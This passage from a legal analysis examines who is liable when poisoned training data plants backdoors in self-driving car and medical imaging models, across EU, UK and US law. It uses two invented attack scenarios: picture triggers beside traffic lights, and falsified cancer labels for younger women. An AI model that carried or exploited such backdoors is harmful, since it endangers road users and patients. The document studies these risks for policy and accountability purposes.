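There is little public evidence about actual practice. Abbaspour and colleagues describe automated pipelines for selecting driving scenes and checking labels, and point to similar systems at Tesla, Aurora and Momenta. Their sources for these systems are mostly the companies' own presentations, which show that the companies collect and relabel data on a large scale but not how often the checks catch errors. The checks also target ordinary mistakes. No published account seems to describe a carmaker or device manufacturer searching a production dataset or model for planted triggers.

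Approval files give the public little evidence of whether manufacturers check training data for poisoning. In 510(k) reviews, FDA generally doesn't assess compliance with the quality regulation, under which many data controls would fall. Public summaries leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends that manufacturers publish the size and source of their datasets and explain how they kept test data independent, but it doesn't recommend publishing the results of a search for poisoning. Under UN Regulation 155, vehicle manufacturers report to the approval authority, not to the public.

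Companies may do this work without publishing it. They have good reasons to keep security tests private, because a detailed account could help an attacker evade them. They could still disclose whether they hash their training files, what share of images two people labelled, and how many confirmed cases they tested in each patient group, since this would reveal little that helps an attacker. A hospital or fleet operator can ask for the same information in a purchase contract, along with the right to have an outside laboratory test the model.

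## Who is liable when poisoned data causes harm

A purchase contract can give a hospital the right to test a model, but its patients haven't signed that contract. If poisoned data injures someone, the claim rests on general liability law. No court seems to have decided such a claim, so the cases below are only analogies. They involve problems such as infected blood, tampered medicine and ordinary faults in driver-assistance software.

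Two invented cases show how the rules would apply. In the first, someone puts screens beside several traffic lights while a developer's cars are recording the streets, and shows a certain picture on each screen whenever the light beside it is green. A year later, the same picture appears beside a red light, and a self-driving car trained on those recordings enters the junction and injures a cyclist.

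In the second example, someone uses an annotator's account at a labelling company to change "malignant" to "benign" on scans of women under 40. A hospital's software then clears a 36-year-old woman's scan, and the radiologist agrees. Another doctor finds her cancer 14 months later.

### What each claimant would have to prove

| Possible defendant | The cyclist would have to prove | The patient would have to prove |
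|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who ran the screens, and that they caused the crash | Who changed the labels, and that this led to the missed cancer |
| Data supplier | Careless checks on the recordings | Careless control over who could change labels |
| Annotator | No realistic claim, since every label was correct | That the annotator changed the labels or was careless with the password |
| Developer of the model | A defect or carelessness that caused the crash | A defect or carelessness that delayed the diagnosis |
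| Manufacturer of the car or device | A defect in the car, including its software | A defect in the device, including its software |
| Operator or hospital | Careless operation; in some countries, only that the car caused the injury | Careless choice or monitoring of the software, or an error by a radiologist it employs |
| Driver or clinician | That the driver had a duty to supervise the car and failed | That a competent radiologist would have found the cancer |

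The attacker is most obviously to blame but may be unknown or unable to pay, so both claimants would seek compensation from a company or an insurer.

The cyclist could win many of these claims without mentioning training data, because a car that drives through a red light has clearly malfunctioned. The patient's case is harder. Even good software misses some cancers, so she has to show that the false labels caused the software to miss hers.

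Suppose sound software would miss a share m₀ of cancers like hers, and the poisoned version misses those and others, a share m₁ in total. Sound software would then have found this share of the missed cancers:

(m₁ − m₀) / m₁

If the poisoning raised the share of cancers the model missed from 10% to 30%, it accounts for 67% of the misses and probably explains the patient's case. If it raised the share from 10% to 18%, it accounts for 44%. No patient could then show from the statistics alone that the poisoning was probably to blame, even though it made the model miss 8 more cancers in every 100. An expert could get better evidence by training a new model on corrected labels and running the patient's scan through it.

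She must also show that the radiologist would have acted on a correct result and that earlier treatment would have helped. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an ordinary misdiagnosis case, the UK's highest court rejected the claim of a man whose late cancer diagnosis had cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, because a cure had been unlikely even before the delay. Some US states allow compensation for the lost chance itself, as Massachusetts's highest court did in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

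### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took care. It covers products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction changed this to "after 8 December", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

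Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a later update could bring an older product under the new rules. The Directive's text supports this only if the update is a substantial modification, which generally means that it changes what the product does in an unforeseen way and also changes or increases its dangers. It is unclear whether routine retraining that accidentally added a backdoor would qualify.

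Software is a product under the Directive, even if a hospital uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The cyclist could sue both the carmaker and the company that supplied the light classifier, and recover the full amount from either. Whichever company paid could then try to recover money from the other.

The liability of a training data supplier is less clear, because the Directive doesn't settle whether a dataset counts as a component. It defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that forms part of a product, and it also covers raw materials. A claimant could argue that a dataset is the raw material of a model. The supplier would reply that information is not a product, and that the finished model contains weights instead of the images and labels.

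The Directive covers companies that sell pretrained models, because these models are software. Volunteers who publish a model free of charge would not be liable, but a manufacturer that built it into a commercial product would be. Annotators provide a service, so a claim against them would depend on national law, as would a claim against a hospital that only uses the software. A hospital that retrains the software takes a bigger risk, because users who train an AI system on their own data could become manufacturers, as Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* points out.

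A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements, and a security weakness can make a product defective. If a defect and an attacker's act together cause an injury, the attacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The claimant must still prove the defect. If the screens had confused the classifier without poisoning, the carmaker could argue that its product was as safe as anyone could expect.

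Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if it came from software under their control. A carmaker that retrains a model on poisoned recordings and sends it to its cars therefore remains liable.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the Directive allows the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

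A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in normal use. Running a red light arguably counts as an obvious malfunction, but missing one cancer does not.

The patient would probably rely on a different presumption, which applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she can show that a defect is likely. She would not have to explain how the model works. Figures showing that the software misses far more cancers in women under 40 than in older women might be enough. The same rule can help her prove the link between the defect and her injury. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

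Later claimants might find it easier to prove a defect. The European Parliament and Council state that a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a model have identical weights, so proof of a backdoor in one should apply to the others.

A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or had reason to know, about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The claim normally expires 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The longer period could matter to a patient with a slow-growing cancer.

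### National versions of the Directive

EU countries have to write the Directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts would apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as they could.

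Germany has since published its new law, on 27 October. It goes further than the Directive on evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Courts can order suppliers and others outside the case to disclose evidence, so the patient could ask for the labelling company's access logs. An independent expert can examine training data before the other side sees them. If the labelling company refused an order, the court could penalise it but would not presume a defect, because that presumption applies only when the defendant withholds evidence.

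At a hearing in April, the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted whether national lawmakers had the power to require disclosure from third parties (Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). But the Directive's introduction lists disclosure by third parties among the matters it does not regulate, which suggests that national lawmakers do have this power.

Each country still sets its own rules for claims based on carelessness. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over reviving such rules.

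### The UK: the insurer pays first

In Great Britain, the cyclist has a simpler route to compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. The car need only be a partial cause of the accident, so the attacker's involvement should not defeat the claim. The insurer can then sue the carmaker or anyone else responsible, and would have to deal with the difficult evidence about training data.

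The scheme covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for replacing that list with an authorisation process. If the driver had to supervise the car, the cyclist would need to prove that the driver was careless or bring a product claim. A policy can exclude an insured person's own injuries if that person made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install a safety-critical update, but the insurer would still have to pay the cyclist.

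Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* notes that the Act doesn't cover recording vehicle data or access to it. This could hamper the insurer's claim against the manufacturer. Bevan (2019) warned in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles* that the cause might be one of many components, a hacker or the driver. He was concerned about individual claimants, whereas an insurer at least has experts and many similar claims to compare.

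The insurer scheme does not apply in Northern Ireland, according to Goudkamp. The new EU Directive applies there but not in Great Britain (Mondaq, *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, 2026).

The patient has no insurer scheme to turn to. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability for defective products even when nobody was at fault. For AI, this usually applies only when the software is part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, which summarises a statement by a panel of legal experts. Software built into a scanner would probably qualify, but a program that the hospital bought separately probably wouldn't. In that case, the patient would have to prove that the developer, the hospital or the radiologist was careless. A hospital is responsible for the carelessness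 of the radiologists it employs, but nobody is responsible for an AI system's errors in the same way.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes to treat all software as a product. It also proposes a compromise for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The defendant could either accept that the product was defective and pay damages that start at 50%, or contest the claim and take on the burden of proving that it was not. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) notes that the EU has no equivalent.

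The proposal would affect how much a manufacturer gains from keeping data records. If the patient's full damages were £400,000, the manufacturer could accept the defect and pay about £200,000. Legal costs aside, contesting the defect makes sense only if the manufacturer thinks it has a better than even chance of winning, and good records improve that chance. A manufacturer without them could settle for half, which may be less than it should pay. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to change the law.

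### The United States: defects, crimes and approved devices

US liability law is mainly state law. Courts commonly distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the manufacturer is liable even if it took every possible care. For a design defect, the claimant usually must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

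The patient could argue that the developer intended to train the model on true diagnoses, so false labels made it depart from its design, much like a bad weld in a car. The developer would answer that every copy matches the model it released, so any fault lies in the design. The patient would then have to propose an alternative, such as checking labels against biopsy results.

Either claimant could also argue that the developer was negligent. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a defendant remains liable despite someone else's crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Published research on backdoors makes poisoning foreseeable in a general sense. The developer could reply that nobody has confirmed an attack on a deployed car or imaging device, so the risk didn't justify expensive precautions.

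In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York rejected claims over Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide after they left the factory. The analogy only partly helps a developer whose training data was poisoned, because the poisoning happens before the model is built, when the developer can still inspect the data.

An attacker's share of the blame can also reduce what the company pays. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), which involved no hacking, a Florida jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for a fatal crash in which a car using Autopilot drove past a stop sign while its driver looked for his phone. Tesla owed the same share of the compensation, plus punitive damages. States differ on whether a jury may divide responsibility between a careless company and a deliberate wrongdoer. In states that allow it, a jury that assigned 60% to the attacker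 could leave the cyclist unable to collect most of the money. The EU rule on third parties would prevent that.

Federal law can block some state claims over medical devices, so a patient's chances of suing over poisoned imaging software could depend on which FDA review the software went through. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, sets federal requirements for the specific device, and state courts can't impose different ones. The patient could therefore sue the manufacturer of an approved device mainly for breaking federal requirements that state law also imposes. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court allowed claims over a device that had gone through the 510(k) process, the usual route for AI imaging software, because that process focuses on equivalence to an existing device rather than on safety.

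Federal law is less of an obstacle to claims by car owners and accident victims. Complying with a federal vehicle safety standard doesn't generally protect a carmaker from a state-law claim, although a claim can fail if it conflicts with a federal policy. No federal standard appears to set requirements for the training data of a traffic-light classifier, so the cyclist's claim is unlikely to conflict with federal policy.

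To win a malpractice claim, a patient must prove that the radiologist fell below the professional standard of care, usually through another radiologist's testimony. If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, trusting the software is a weak defence. The claim will probably fail if most competent radiologists would also have missed it, and the patient would then have to sue the software's developer or the hospital. Many US radiologists work for separate practices, so the hospital may not be responsible for their errors.

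### Is an undetected backdoor a defect?

The cyclist has a strong argument that the car was less safe than the public could expect. Drivers expect to see pictures and advertisements beside the road, and a picture next to a red light wouldn't make a competent human driver think the light was green. Manufacturers could argue that no product can withstand every criminal, and that a car isn't defective just because a vandal can cut its brake lines. But the vandal damages a sound car after it is sold, whereas a poisoned car already has the dangerous rule in its weights at the time of sale.

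The patient's argument is less straightforward because people know that diagnostic software makes mistakes. She can say that people don't expect falsified labels to make it fail one age group. The manufacturer might point out that the software's overall accuracy matched its published figure, but that is a weak answer if detection dropped sharply for women under 40.

Liability is harder to establish when a backdoor has not injured anyone. In *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022), a US appeals court rejected claims by vehicle owners who said they had overpaid for Jeeps and other cars with a security flaw. Nobody had hacked their cars, and the court found no adequate evidence of a financial loss. The Directive also requires an injury, damage to property or a loss of personal data.

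Even if a backdoor is a defect, the Directive exempts the manufacturer from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the manufacturer can't rely on its own engineers' ignorance of backdoors. The relevant period can include the time after sale when the manufacturer still controls the software, so a method for finding such backdoors published three years after a car went on sale might defeat this defence.

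No current search finds every backdoor, so a manufacturer could argue that nobody could have found the one that caused the harm. European courts disagreed about a similar defence for infected blood under the 1985 directive, which has almost identical wording. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court rejected the defence for blood infected with hepatitis C because the suppliers knew that some bags carried the virus, even when no test could identify which ones. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV because tests could not yet detect the virus in a recently infected donor.

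The defence would probably fail under the English approach for the familiar kinds of backdoor, because researchers have described them for years. It could succeed under the Dutch approach if no available method would have revealed the particular backdoor.

Claimants could reply that a defect counts as discoverable if it could be found in the training data, even if it couldn't be found in the finished model. Checking labels against pathology reports could have exposed the changes, and counting how often each picture appeared with each light colour could have exposed the screens. The defence, as worded, depends on whether discovery was possible and doesn't mention cost.

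This reply works less well if the attacker altered a scan before the hospital exported it, because a provenance record would then show an apparently unbroken history for a poisoned image. The reply also assumes that someone would have known what to look for. Searching street scenes for a suspicious picture requires a theory about the attacker, while anyone checking a scan can look up the biopsy result without one. The defence is therefore weaker against the patient's claim than against the cyclist's.

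Whether a producer can use the development risks defence also depends on where the claim is brought. Finland plans to keep excluding it altogether, while Germany retains it for most products, according to Reed Smith. The British version applies a test of whether a producer of similar products might have been expected to discover the defect. This sounds more generous to manufacturers, and Bevan worried that a company like Tesla could use it for its newest technology. The Law Commission proposes to keep the defence. In the US, evidence about the state of the art can help a company defend its design but usually doesn't help against a claim of a manufacturing defect, so the outcome could depend on which kind of defect a poisoned model is considered to have.

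### When the data records are missing

A company that keeps detailed records of its training data may give claimants the evidence they need. The EU presumption against defendants who withhold evidence applies to material at their disposal, so it may not cover records that a company never kept.

A manufacturer without records would still be in a difficult position under the Directive. The missing records help the patient show that proof is excessively difficult. The manufacturer must also prove its defences, and it can hardly show that a backdoor was undiscoverable if it doesn't know where the images came from. If the law required the records, for example under the AI Act once its duties apply to medical devices, their absence might support a presumption of defect. The manufacturer would probably argue, though, that a documentation rule isn't meant to prevent missed cancers.

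English courts can draw conclusions from missing evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company had failed to measure noise levels on its ships, and a worker sued over his hearing loss. The Court of Appeal held that the company could not benefit from the lack of measurements it should have made. A patient could make the same argument against a developer that had a duty to record who changed its labels but failed to do so.

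US federal courts treat losing evidence differently from never having it. If a company fails to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can also tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to keep them from its opponent. A company that never recorded the origin of its data faces no such penalty, although the claimant can present the lack of records as evidence of carelessness.

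The cyclist depends less on these records but may need the car's log to prove that the car was driving itself and that the light was red. In the *Benavides* case, Tesla said it could not find important crash data, and an expert for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer. Nobody could recover a missing training set that way, because the car stores only the trained weights.
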